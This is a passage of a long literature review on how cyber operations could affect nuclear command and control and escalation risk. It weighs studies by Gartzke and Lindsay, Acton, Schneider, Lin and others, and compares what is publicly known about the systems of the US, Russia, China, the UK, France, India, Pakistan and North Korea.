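Gartzke and Lindsay derive these predictions from theory and do not test them against real crises, which would be very difficult given the secrecy around both nuclear command and hacking. They also assume that nuclear-armed rivals would agree about the balance of power if there were no hacking, which they admit is a strong assumption. They conclude, much more modestly than their title suggests, that cyber operations against NC3 slightly increase a risk of nuclear war that remains tiny, but that even a slight increase matters because the consequences would be so terrible.

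Gartzke and Lindsay's best evidence that a government might try such an attack comes from the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a source in NATO, about an American programme called CANOPY WING. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use simulated voices to replace genuine orders with false ones. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that nobody would do this without also attacking the Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviet Union would soon recover its communications and expect the worst. If they are right, a country that disabled its adversary's command and control by hacking might well be the first to use nuclear weapons. But they describe the details as sketchy, and the documents are not evidence that the operation would have worked.

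Lindsay's later paper for the Nautilus Institute, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, distinguished the danger of miscalculation from the danger of confusion in complicated systems. It also stressed how hard it would be to get into NC3 and remain hidden. That difficulty makes the secret advantage in the invented example less likely to arise.

### Acton and the systems that do two jobs

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, is more worried that the victim of a cyber intrusion will fear that the intruder wants to interfere with its nuclear weapons, even though the intruder may not. His *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) mentions the cyber commitment problem only in a footnote, among risks that he judges less serious than the misunderstandings he examines.

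The argument builds on his article *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Each side in a conventional war would have strong reasons to attack the other's entangled satellites, radars and communications, so a country could lose much of its nuclear command system in a war that neither side had meant to become nuclear.

In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) describe three ways a cyberattack could lead to nuclear use. One is crisis instability, in which a country fears it is about to lose its nuclear weapons and feels pressure to use them, or threaten to, while it still can. They think this is mainly a danger for China and Russia, because the United States is more confident that its weapons would survive.

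The United States might instead misread the purpose of an attack, in what they call misinterpreted warning. Russia might attack American early-warning satellites or radars because they were helping defences in Europe shoot down its conventional missiles. The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War* quotes Acton's concern that Washington would see such an attack as a way to get nuclear missiles past American homeland defences.

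Their other mechanism, the damage-limitation window, does not require anyone to expect an imminent nuclear attack. If a nuclear war began, the United States would try to destroy enemy missiles before they could be fired, and would need very good sensors and communications to find them. If it were losing those systems in a conventional war, it might act before it lost the ability to find the missiles. That might mean striking anti-satellite weapons deep inside the enemy's territory, which would frighten the enemy.

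Acton argues in his 2020 article that cyber operations add further ways of making a mistake. The victim might misread spying as sabotage. Malware meant for a conventional network might spread to a nuclear one. Or a country at war might find malware planted by a third country and blame its enemy. In each case, whoever carried out the operation might have thought it fairly harmless.

### Testing the steps from espionage to escalation

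If a country breaks into a rival's communications network to collect intelligence during a conventional war, several things have to happen before this leads to nuclear use. The evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

The network under attack must serve nuclear forces or connect to something that does. Such sharing between nuclear and conventional forces is well documented for the United States, which acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars also help defend against conventional missiles. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, adds that American cost-cutting after the Cold War left fewer backups. Acton and colleagues are sure that Russia also has some shared systems, but say only that China may have them.

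Peczeli and Bahney (2021) point out that states were already putting nuclear and conventional systems in the same places during the Cold War. This did not lead to nuclear war, but the superpowers never fought each other directly in the kind of conventional war that worries Acton.

Next, the rival has to get into the network. It certainly has a motive, since every nuclear-armed state wants to know whether its enemy is preparing to launch. Spying from inside the network might let it watch continuously, whereas a satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view. Whether it could get in is more doubtful, and Acton himself thinks nuclear networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere.

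The victim must also notice something, because an undetected intrusion causes no alarm. Acton replies that a state may suspect an intrusion even when none has occurred. If equipment fails because it is old or badly designed, its operators may blame a hacker, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. A government that thinks it could not detect a sophisticated attack may suspect one even when everything seems to be working. These false suspicions make the danger greater than the number of real intrusions would suggest, but they also make Acton's theory harder to test.

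Mistaking espionage for an attack is the most plausible step from a cyber intrusion to nuclear use, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) raised the same concern. Leaders may have to make a decision before technicians can work out what a piece of malware does. Even if technicians establish that it can only collect information, the intruder might use the same vulnerability to introduce more harmful malware.

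A real incident shows how readily officials can blame a cyberattack on the enemy they already have in mind. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, a White House official, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The hackers were actually teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. They did not break into nuclear systems, and the incident did not cause a nuclear crisis.

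*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines the same step for China and the United States. It assesses whether either country might use force after discovering an intruder, based on leaders' views, how each country organises its cyber operations, and the history of hacking between them. It concludes that the risk of unintended escalation "cannot be dismissed", a cautious conclusion that even a very small risk would justify.

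The last step, from alarm to nuclear use, has the weakest support. A frightened government has many other options, such as moving its missiles, putting bombers on alert or making threats. These would be dangerous but would leave time to step back. Acton also argues that a cyberattack could at best be a "pause button", because a state would eventually find another way to send its orders. A government that knows this has less reason to fire at once, unless it expects missiles to arrive during the pause. Russia did not use nuclear weapons even after Ukraine's Operation Spider Web had destroyed some of its nuclear-capable bombers.

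The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review warned that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its command and warning systems. But according to an article in War on the Rocks, such a response would be logical only if the systems had no other use. They also help defend against conventional missiles, so an attack on them need not mean that a nuclear strike is coming.

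Acton and colleagues report that experts in China and Russia generally do not consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk. The researchers think this attitude increases the danger, because leaders who do not believe escalation can be inadvertent are more likely to see an ambiguous event as deliberate. That may well be true, but it only supports the claim that a government could misread an event, not that it would then use nuclear weapons.

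### How Acton would reduce the risk

Most of Acton's proposals would make mistakes less likely without requiring an agreement. Like NTI, he wants the president to approve any cyber operation against another country's nuclear forces, but he also wants planners to offer at least one alternative that avoids those forces entirely. He wants people who study foreign leaders to help judge the risk, because the hackers who plan an operation usually have no training in predicting how a frightened government would react. He also thinks fear of retaliation might enforce the kind of pledge NTI proposed, even if nobody could verify it.

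Some of Acton's ideas have little to do with computers. A military could stop tracking its own mobile missiles so that a spy in its network could not learn where they were. The United States already does something similar with its missile submarines, whose exact location on patrol only the crew knows. Acton also suggests that a larger NATO force in the Baltic region could reduce one source of danger, although Russia would consider it provocative. With only a few troops there, NATO might have to strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements.

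### A wargame with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame with 580 players to test three competing theories of how people behave when they learn that a nuclear command system is vulnerable. Fear might make them strike first, uncertainty might make them cautious, or confidence in their own hacking might make them aggressive.

The game was part of a series that the Hoover Institution's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative says was designed as an experiment to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability. Each team played a government in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a way into the rival's NC3 and whether its own NC3 was vulnerable, and compared the teams' decisions. Schneider told The Record that she generally puts players in groups of four to six, with roles such as head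 of state or finance minister. With groups of that size, 580 players would make between 97 and 145 teams.

Schneider and colleagues found that fear and uncertainty about vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. They saw more danger in teams that had access to the other side's systems, because overconfidence in that access encouraged more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams, however, were more inclined to give launch authority to lower-level commanders or to experiment with automation, which could lead to an accident.

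This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's theory that a secret advantage makes its owner too bold. It gives less support to the version of Acton's theory in which a government launches its nuclear weapons because it fears losing them. But the vulnerable teams' behaviour fits another part of Acton's argument quite well. He predicts that vulnerable states will delegate launch authority, and suggests that they might remove the electronic locks from their weapons in case a hacker used the locks to block an authorised launch.

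A wargame is only a rough guide to a real crisis. The players knew that nobody would die, and the organisers could tell them about a flaw with a certainty that no spy could offer a president. The sample was also smaller than the number of players suggests, since each team made its decisions together and only a fraction of the teams played each version of the game. The results are still more informative than another imagined scenario, because the researchers could compare what people did with and without a cyber advantage.

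Other research also suggests that people react to cyberattacks with restraint. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber operations, conventional wars, wargames and surveys, and reports that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and may sometimes make a crisis calmer. One possible reason is that cyberattacks do not arouse the same emotions as more visible kinds of force. But most real incidents were far less serious than an attack on nuclear command would be, so they are weak evidence of how a leader would react to one.

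### Lin's case for simpler command systems

Lin (2021), a cyber policy specialist at Stanford University, takes two dangers seriously in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*. A deliberate cyberattack might leave the United States unable to retaliate when it should, or the United States might escalate by mistake, either because it misread an intrusion that had no nuclear purpose or because someone was trying to provoke it. The book is mainly about how to design and manage the American system during its modernisation.

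Lin's central argument, which he makes in an interview with the Hoover Institution, is that nuclear weapons systems have become easier to attack as they have become more complex. He says computers now take part in every step of operating the weapons. He wants designers to resist adding functions that NC3 does not really need. A system that only carries launch orders might be small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. If it also has to handle video calls, planning software and messages to conventional forces, engineers have much more code to check, and the system probably has more connections to other networks.

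Simplifying a system means giving up functions that people usually added for a reason. A president with less than ten minutes to decide might benefit a great deal from better pictures of what the sensors have seen. A description of Lin's interview with New Books in National Security (2021) lists this conflict between functionality and security as one of three trade-offs. Another is between usability and security, since a system that is harder to break into is often harder to use in a hurry. The third, a form of the old conflict between "always" and "never", is between integrity (nobody has altered or forged an order) and reliability (the system works when needed).

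Futter also recommended simplicity, and the Engineering Ethics Blog observes that some of his principles run against the tendencies of modern computer networks. This is an obstacle because the contractors who build a new command system will mostly be used to building modern networks. But leaving a function out of a system during design is easier than removing it later, so Lin's advice is most useful during a modernisation.

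### Simple parts, but more than one of them

A simple system can still be fragile. Schneider argues that earlier work on cyber and nuclear stability neglected the structure of the network. A network with a few large centres is efficient and easy to control, but losing one centre can bring down much of the rest. A network with many small centres and several routes between them can keep working after losing quite a few of them. The internet survives so many failures because it is built this way.

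She uses this idea to predict which kind of nuclear danger each network would create:

- A few large centres used only for nuclear forces would create the greatest temptation to attack deliberately, since an attacker would know what it was hitting and could expect a large effect.
- A few large centres shared with conventional forces would carry the highest risk of unintended escalation.
- Many small centres shared with conventional forces would be harder to destroy, but their complexity would carry the highest risk of accidental use.
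- Many small centres used only for nuclear forces would resist a cyberattack best, but would be the least efficient and the most expensive.

Schneider does not test these hypotheses by measuring any country's actual network. They do suggest a problem with NTI's view that governments should consider separating nuclear from conventional systems. Separation would make it much harder to hit a nuclear system by accident, but it would also give a deliberate attacker a clearer target. If the new nuclear system had only one or two centres, it might be more dangerous than the shared system it replaced.

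Modern warning systems collect data from many kinds of sensors, so Schneider thinks an attack on any one sensor would do much less harm than in the past. But the data go to only a few places for analysis. She is particularly worried that someone might alter the information there, because even a small change could make officers distrust everything on their screens. Lewis and Unal had a similar worry.

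Lin's advice and Schneider's are compatible if each system has only a few functions and several different systems can perform them. The United States could, for example, have two independent ways of sending a launch order, each with few functions and different equipment, so that one flaw would not disable both. A duplicate that does very little may be hard to defend in a budget, especially after decades in which the United States saved money by reducing its backups. Gartzke and Lindsay also recommend backups and a mixture of equipment, including some older technology, and add that a government should find a way to let its rivals know that its orders would still get through. A rival that does not know about the backups may still believe that a cyberattack would protect it from retaliation.

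## The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France in the studies

Schneider's predictions about large and small command centres would be most useful if researchers knew which kind of network each country had, but mostly they do not. A country's missiles, geography and rules for nuclear use are often public, but governments rarely reveal who made their command computers or what they connect to. A fair comparison has to ask the same questions about each state: what is public about its NC3, which features raise or lower its exposure to cyberattack, who says so and on what evidence, and what outsiders cannot tell.

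### The United States as the yardstick

The United States publishes far more than the other four, and much of what it publishes describes security weaknesses. Unal and Lewis describe a 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver, in which the National Security Agency found that hackers could get into the military's telecommunications through commercial software. They also cite the GAO's 2008 study of Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American warheads, which found weaknesses in how the laboratory identified users, encrypted sensitive information and monitored its own security rules. They cite no comparable Russian or Chinese audits.

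A country with more published flaws in its command systems may have fewer left to repair. Suppose two countries each have ten serious flaws. Auditors in the first publish eight, and officials repair six. In the second, a journalist uncovers one, and nobody repairs anything. A researcher who counts published flaws will find eight in the first country and one in the second, although the first has only four left and the second still has ten. Disclosure and repair do often go together. After Eligible Receiver, for example, the US military bought software to detect intruders, and within months it used the software to identify a real attack.

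Secrecy may still give the second country some protection, because attackers also know less about it. But a foreign intelligence agency can find out things that a think tank cannot, so secrecy probably hides more from researchers than from the attackers who matter most.

The American system's great size and the Pentagon's efforts to connect more of it do seem to increase its exposure. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would link sensors and communications across all the armed services. Defence officials have indicated that it will be "intertwined" with NC3, which would make it harder for an intruder to tell which parts were nuclear.

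The system also relies on civilian infrastructure. Command systems need electricity, and Levite and colleagues count power supplies as part of NC3. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) reports that Chinese hacking campaigns such as Volt Typhoon got deep into American critical infrastructure in 2024 and could disrupt the US military in a conflict. Volt Typhoon is good evidence that China wants to be able to interfere with American forces, but it is not evidence that anyone has reached the nuclear command system.

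The most important question is how well nuclear systems would withstand the most capable attackers, and even for the United States it has no public answer. According to Levite and colleagues, the Defense Science Board warned in 2013 that most US nuclear systems had never been assessed end to end against such attackers. Congress has since required yearly assessments, but outsiders do not know the results.

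### Russia: a backup for a broken chain of command

The best-known part of Russia's command system is Perimeter, a Soviet backup meant to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. In the usual account, Soviet leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If the system then lost contact with the General Staff and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, it could launch a rocket that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. The rocket would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as it flew across the country.

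Writers disagree about whether people had any part in carrying out Perimeter's launch order. Unal and Lewis write that the system "was believed to be designed to respond to a strike automatically", citing an article from the Russian outlet Russia Beyond. They also cite Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who wrote in 1994 that the system was never fully automatic and that only its crew could carry out the launch order. Yarynich had served in the forces concerned, so his account deserves more weight than a news article written two decades later. But it describes the Cold War system, and Unal and Lewis leave open how much automation Russia has now. Their mistake about the Kanyon torpedo is another reason not to rely on them about Russian automation.

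The dispute matters for cyber risk. Perimeter monitors for two signs of disaster, silence from Moscow and evidence of explosions, and an intruder might be able to fake either. If the system were fully automatic, two false inputs during a crisis could be enough to start a nuclear war. If a crew makes the final decision, they can hesitate, as Petrov did in 1983. But they would be in a bunker, out of contact with their superiors, and would have even less information than Petrov had.

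Perimeter also makes some attacks less attractive. A country that hoped to prevent Russian retaliation by cutting communications would have to disable this backup system as well, and could not be sure it had found all of it. Russian leaders who trust the backup can wait for better information, because their own deaths would not prevent a response. Perimeter may therefore reduce the pressure to launch on warning, but only if the leaders think it works, and a suspected intrusion could destroy that confidence.

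Russia needs the extra time because its warning times are about as short as America's. For most of 2015, however, it had no working early-warning satellites and relied on ground radars, which detect a missile only after it has climbed above the horizon. Russia could not have checked a radar warning against a satellite. It has since launched new satellites, but the gap shows that a country can lose dual phenomenology without being attacked.

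The radars pose a different danger because Russia also uses them to track objects in space, which could help it attack American satellites (Acton, 2018). In a conventional war, the United States might want to disable the radars to protect its satellites, and Russia could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Levite and colleagues see strong evidence that Russian military and defence officials worry about cyberattacks on their command systems, so such an intrusion would confirm an existing fear.

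Unal and Lewis give weak evidence that Russia has become more dependent on foreign parts. They write that Russia was understood until recently to use only domestic computer hardware but had now begun to import it. Their source for the old policy is a 2015 post on the military blog Foxtrot Alpha. Their source for the change is a 2013 web page, two years older, about a chipmaker that had acquired IBM's technology for producing chips. Judging by its title, that page is also about buying the means to make chips rather than importing them.

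The claim may still be true. Since 2022, investigators have found Western chips in Russian missiles recovered in Ukraine, including the Kh-101, a conventional cruise missile that has a nuclear-armed version. Russia now gets many such parts through middlemen to avoid sanctions, which makes them hard to trace. A saboteur could take advantage of this, but not easily, because they would have little idea which weapon an ordinary commercial chip would end up in. We can also learn very little from chips in a cruise missile about the computers that carry Russia's launch orders.

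### China: one command system for two kinds of missile

The study by Levite and colleagues is the most unusual of the country studies because Chinese and American researchers wrote it together. The Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began the project in 2017. The two teams met in Washington, Beijing and Shanghai, held more than ten online seminars, and went through the English and Chinese texts word by word. They consulted Chinese experts, including some from the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, and from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear warheads.

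Despite these contacts, the researchers used public sources and write that they do not know the details of either country's ability to attack the other's NC3 or defend its own. Their paper is therefore much better evidence of Chinese specialists' fears than of how Chinese systems work.

The Chinese experts strongly believed that China was the weaker side in cyberspace. They worried that the United States might disable China's small nuclear force before it could retaliate, and had noticed reports of American cyber operations against North Korean missiles. Levite and colleagues warn that China could therefore interpret any intrusion into its nuclear systems as a deliberate American attack on its deterrent.

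Chinese experts assume Washington knows that China does not intend to disable America's much larger nuclear force. Chinese hackers who entered an American command network to look for signs of an attack might therefore not realise how threatening this would look. The American participants did not share the assumption, and some doubted that China's leaders properly supervised their hackers. They had seen no sign of a review process like the American one. But China does not publicly discuss having offensive cyber capabilities, so it would be unlikely to publish its rules for using them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether China's oversight is weaker than America's or only more secret.

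Levite and colleagues write that China "may already be using" one command and control system for both its conventional and its nuclear missiles. The PLA's Rocket Force operates both kinds, and some of China's long-range radars may also serve both. If the command system is shared, an American intruder trying to delay a conventional missile attack on Taiwan could end up in the network that carries nuclear orders. Acton adds that China seems particularly concerned about cyber operations against dual-use systems.

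Two more specialised studies deal with China's command system itself: Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, which the Nautilus Institute published in 2019, and a 2024 report by Peter Wood, Alex Stone and Thomas Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute. That institute belongs to the US Air Force, so its work is not independent in the way that Carnegie's is, although an air force has good reason to want an accurate picture of a rival. The 2024 report quotes Cunningham on two important points, who can authorise a launch and what infrastructure nuclear and conventional forces share, so the studies' agreement on those points is closer to one finding than to two.

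Kania (2025) traces China's military communications to nationwide fibre-optic networks, which the PLA supplemented with satellites and short-wave radio. Fibre-optic cable is very hard to jam, and having three kinds of link makes a commander harder to cut off. But Kania also connects this growth with China's policy of integrating civilian and military development. If military messages share cables, buildings or suppliers with civilian ones, an intruder has more possible entry points.

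#### Why early warning changes the problem

For decades China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. A false alarm was not especially dangerous under this policy, because China did not plan to launch on warning alone. Since then China has launched early-warning satellites, built large radars and dug hundreds of new missile silos. Recent Pentagon reports describe a move towards what the PLA calls "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning.

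The case for the change is that silos cannot be moved. If China fears that the United States could destroy its silos in a first strike, it can deter one by threatening to launch the missiles in them before the American missiles arrive. Supporters can also argue that this is compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since the other side would already have fired, but that is true only if the warning is correct. Critics worry about false alarms, and China has had much less time than the United States or Russia to learn how its warning systems go wrong.

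Launch on warning would also be a poor response to China's fear of hackers. Levite and colleagues list it among the risky policies a state might adopt when it worries about the survival of its forces. It would protect the missiles from destruction on the ground, but China would then depend on satellites, radars, data links and computers that all had to work within minutes. A state that waits until it has been hit needs much less of this equipment, though it does need a command system that can survive the attack.

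Levite and colleagues see a similar trade-off in the expansion of China's nuclear forces. They reason that more missiles of more kinds would be harder to destroy, which might make Chinese leaders less anxious, but would also give intruders more to attack, because a network with more nodes has more potential vulnerabilities. By Schneider's reasoning, the number of nodes matters less than whether others can take over when one fails. Public sources do not establish how China's new warning sensors fit together, or whether its leaders would insist on confirmation from two kinds of sensor before firing.

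#### A pledge that Chinese experts liked and Americans did not

The two teams also discussed three versions of a promise to stay out of each other's core NC3. The governments could agree on a general description of what was off limits, or each could give the other a list of protected systems. In the third version, they would exchange no list, and a country that detected an intruder in a core system would tell the other, which would be expected to withdraw at once.

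The last version avoids giving a rival a list of targets, but a country that complains about an intruder reveals that it can detect that intruder, who may then return with something better hidden. The complaint might also be wrong, and an innocent government would have nothing to withdraw and no way to prove that.

Chinese participants generally welcomed the idea of a ban, while most of the American experts thought it inadvisable or impractical. These positions fit their interests, since China has more to gain from a ban if it is the weaker side in cyberspace, and the United States would lose a possible source of warning. The positions were reversed on hackers working for third parties. American experts wanted each government to control groups operating from its territory, but the Chinese doubted that this was feasible in the political climate of the time.

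Two years later, NTI put a similar promise first among its proposals for the United States and Russia. Different experts were involved, so American experts had not necessarily changed their minds. They may also find the promise easier to accept with Russia, because Washington and Moscow have long dealt with each other on the basis that each could destroy the other. The United States has never accepted this as the basis of its relations with China, and Levite and colleagues think the lack of such acceptance makes every other reassurance harder to give.

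They had more confidence in steps that each country could take alone. Before approving a cyber operation, officials would assess its technical side effects, its legality, who controlled it, what intelligence they might lose and how a foreign government would react if it found out. These checks could reduce the risk even if the two countries didn't trust each other. Yuan (2026) reviews a more recent debate among Chinese specialists about the use of AI in nuclear command.

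### The United Kingdom: safe at sea, less safe in port

Britain has only one nuclear weapon system, four Vanguard-class submarines armed with American-made Trident missiles. One submarine is always on patrol, carrying up to forty warheads on eight missiles. Most of the British debate is about how much being at sea protects the submarines from cyberattack.

The most prominent British warning came from Des Browne, a former defence secretary, who said in 2015 that British nuclear weapons could "be rendered obsolete by hackers". Without a full assessment, he said, a future prime minister might not be sure of having a reliable deterrent. Futter (2016) reports in *Is Trident safe from cyber attack?* that Browne based this on personal experience and on the Defense Science Board's 2013 study of the American military. Britain buys its missiles from the United States, so the study's findings may well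 apply to them, but they provide little evidence about British-built submarines or British communications.

Futter wrote for the European Leadership Network, a think tank whose advisory board included Browne. According to The Herald, he concluded that nobody will ever be able to say that Britain's nuclear weapons are entirely safe from cyberattack. The same is true of any computer system, so this doesn't settle how worried anyone should be. The Herald also reported evidence in the paper that hackers had tried to compromise radio communications used to send launch orders. This may refer to the American transmitter in Maine, but Blair described only a security hole that the Pentagon had found there, not an attempted attack.

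The most detailed study is Abaimov and Ingram's *Hacking UK Trident* (2017). They wrote it for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank that promotes nuclear disarmament. They used only public sources and do not regard their conclusions as definitive.

Abaimov and Ingram accept that the submarine's networks have no connection to the internet or any civilian network, which severely limits what a remote hacker could do to a submarine on patrol. They see the main danger before the patrol, when someone might introduce malware during construction of the submarine or its missiles, a refit, or a software update. The malware could then stay inactive until a particular event. The submarine also receives regular radio transmissions from shore, which might carry false information or activate malware already on board. These transmissions carry little data, so they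 would be a poor way to introduce anything complicated.

They call the claim that nobody can penetrate Trident's isolated systems false. The Ministry of Defence has given assurances that outsiders cannot breach a submarine's operating systems at sea because it has no internet connection there, according to a press report quoted in BASIC's *Report highlights Trident nuclear hack vulnerabilities*. The two sides are partly addressing different risks, since a submarine that is out of reach on patrol can still have left port with a problem on board. The ministry also said in 2016 that it continually assesses the whole programme against threats that include cyberattack, but outsiders have not seen the assessments.

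Abaimov and Ingram think the main cyber threat to Trident comes from states with large intelligence services, and they dismiss the idea of a teenage hacker starting a nuclear war from a basement. They also consider states more likely attackers than terrorists, although a Trident crew member publicly complained in 2015 about lax security at the Faslane naval base and said he feared that terrorists might get in. Terrorists who reached a submarine in port might do a lot of damage, but they would find it much harder to write malware that worked months later, when the submarine was under the Atlantic.

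Abaimov and Ingram also raise much more speculative future possibilities, such as data storage implanted under a sailor's skin, or underwater drones that attack a submarine's computers at close range. The exposure of suppliers is a more immediate problem. In one of their fictional scenarios, a foreign navy steals submarine designs from a British subcontractor. Britain's new Dreadnought-class submarines are due in the early 2030s and may serve into the 2060s, so a flaw introduced during construction could last for decades. Abaimov and Ingram want cyber protection to have the highest priority at every stage of building them, and expect this to be expensive.

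A false alarm caused by a cyberattack would put much less pressure on a British prime minister than on an American president. Britain has no need to launch on warning because an enemy is unlikely to find a submarine at sea. Its submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire.

Each prime minister writes the submarine commanders a letter of instructions, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the British government. Like Perimeter, the letters mean that an enemy cannot prevent retaliation simply by cutting communications. However, after a long period without contact, a crew might wrongly conclude from a blocked signal that the government had been destroyed. The crew would have time to check other signs, and an attacker would have to block or fake many of them for a long time. This mistake is therefore unlikely, although neither the letters' contents nor the full procedure for deciding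 when to open them is public.

The British studies are also closely connected. Abaimov and Ingram set out to apply and extend an earlier paper by Futter for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Unal and Lewis then cited Abaimov and Ingram for the point that a breach could happen while a submarine is in dock. That point is sensible and can be supported without secret information, but the three publications that make it are not independent sources for it.

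### France: mostly inference

France gets very little attention in this literature. When Levite and colleagues reviewed earlier work on cyber threats to nuclear systems, they mentioned specific concerns about American, British and Russian systems but none about French ones. The European Leadership Network included France in a 2023 comparison of the five states, but its subject was AI in nuclear command. French institutes write a good deal about the country's nuclear doctrine, and the shortage of independent work on cyber vulnerability may be less severe in French than in English.

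According to public information, France has four missile submarines and keeps at least one on patrol, so Abaimov and Ingram's reasoning should apply to it. An intruder would find a submarine hard to reach at sea and easier to reach during construction and maintenance. France gave up its land-based missiles in the 1990s, so it has no silos to lose in a surprise attack and, like Britain, has little reason to launch on warning.

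Unlike Britain, France builds its own submarine missiles, which reduces its dependence on a foreign government. Its supply chain could still be vulnerable, because the builders may buy ordinary commercial chips and software, and a small national industry may have fewer alternative suppliers if one is compromised. France also arms Rafale fighter aircraft with nuclear missiles, and Rafales fly conventional missions too. An attack on the computers that support those aircraft, or on the networks at their bases, could affect both roles. Britain has less of this problem because its nuclear force consists only of submarines.

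The French president decides on nuclear use, but outsiders know little about how the order would reach crews, how they would authenticate it or whether anyone has tested the system against a capable attacker. Berghofer assumes that France has strong safeguards, which is plausible for a rich country with sixty years' experience of nuclear weapons, but nobody outside the government can check. France's limited coverage in the studies is therefore not evidence that it is safer than the United States.

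### The answers side by side

The entries under "raises" and "lowers" come from evidence of very different quality, so the table cannot rank the five states.

| State | What is public | What raises exposure | What lowers exposure | Main studies and their evidence | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Structure of NC3, launch procedure, some audits | Size; growing links with conventional systems; launch on warning | Published flaws often lead to repairs; several ways to send an order | Defense Science Board, from official access; NTI and Unal and Lewis, from public documents | Results of recent tests and of the 2022–2024 fail-safe review |
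| Russia | Existence of Perimeter; warning radars and satellites | Short warning times; radars with two jobs; probably foreign chips | Perimeter makes cutting communications less useful | Unal and Lewis, from press articles and a retired officer; Acton, from the radars' known uses | How automatic Perimeter is now; who supplies command computers |
| China | New silos, satellites and radars; a missile force with both conventional and nuclear weapons | Possible shared command system; a move towards launch on warning | Several kinds of communication link; a tradition of waiting before retaliating | Levite and colleagues, from public sources and expert talks; Cunningham, whom the US Air Force's institute quotes | Whether the command system is really shared; how leaders would confirm a warning |
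| United Kingdom | Four submarines, one always on patrol; American missiles | Construction, refits and software updates; reliance on suppliers | Isolation at sea; no need to launch on warning; letters to commanders | Abaimov and Ingram and Futter, from public sources, some of them American | Results of the defence ministry's own assessments |
| France | Submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft; the president decides | Probably maintenance in port; aircraft with two roles | Isolation at sea; French-built missiles; no need to launch on warning | No detailed study comparable to the British ones; mostly inference from the arsenal | Almost everything about communications, authentication and testing |

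## India, Pakistan and North Korea in the studies

Outsiders know more about who commands the nuclear weapons of India, Pakistan and North Korea than about the equipment that carries the orders. Many of the best descriptions come from a January 2019 meeting at Stanford University, where fifty specialists compared nuclear command systems. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) summarised the discussion, and the Nautilus Institute published papers on individual countries. Israel is almost absent from the cyber studies, although UNIDIR's *Engaging the Non-NPT Nuclear-Armed States* (2023) includes it in a wider discussion of nuclear risk.

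The country papers come from people in very different positions. Ramana and Borja (2019) wrote *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* as academics in Canada. Khan (2019), a former brigadier in Pakistan's army, describes the Pakistani system in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. Cheon (2019), a South Korean army officer, relies partly on defectors from the North for *DPRK's NC3 System*.

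| | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order nuclear use | The prime minister, through a Political Council | A National Command Authority chaired by the prime minister, with the military dominant in practice | Kim Jong Un alone |
| Warheads in peacetime | Traditionally in parts, with separate organisations; possibly now on some missiles | Apart from the missiles, under military guard | Probably apart from the missiles, with the ruling party |
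| Communications | Hardened links with backups, according to a former official | A dedicated nuclear network with backups | Probably buried fibre-optic cable, with radio and couriers as backup |
| Warning of attack | Two Israeli-made radars, with satellites to follow | Not yet able to give reliable, timely warning | Almost nothing public |

Some of these findings are less certain than others. The idea that a tampered chip or a blocked communications link could cause trouble comes from computing in general and from American experience, and it probably applies everywhere. The American launch timetable does not apply everywhere, because missiles that can leave their silos two minutes after an order must already carry warheads, and most Indian and Pakistani missiles apparently do not carry them in peacetime.

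### A forged order and a missile without a warhead

Ramana and Borja report that three Indian organisations traditionally held different parts of a nuclear weapon. The Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores, a defence research agency held the rest of the warheads, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft.

If an intruder sent a convincing launch order to an Indian missile unit under this arrangement, the crew could not carry it out alone, because their missile would have no nuclear components on it. They would need the other two organisations to deliver and assemble their parts, and each would expect its own instructions. The intruder would therefore have to deceive all three organisations and keep up the deception while people moved and assembled the weapon. During that time, anyone involved could telephone to ask whether the order was real.

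Indian experts and officials made a similar argument when they met Americans in New Delhi in February 2025, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). They said that India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first allows it to keep its forces on low alert and its warheads off its missiles, which reduces the risk of unauthorised use. This is a good argument, and it applies whether the unauthorised use would come from a forged order or a disobedient officer.

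The same arrangement makes a disabling attack easier, because a genuine order has to set the whole process in motion and there are more messages a saboteur could block. India can tolerate some delay because it plans to retaliate after an attack, not during one. It also has an alternative chain of command. In the 1990s a former head of India's defence research agency said that if a nuclear weapon destroyed New Delhi, a certain commander would go to a safe, open a book and follow it step by step. Instructions in a book cannot be hacked, but it is not publicly known whether India still uses this procedure.

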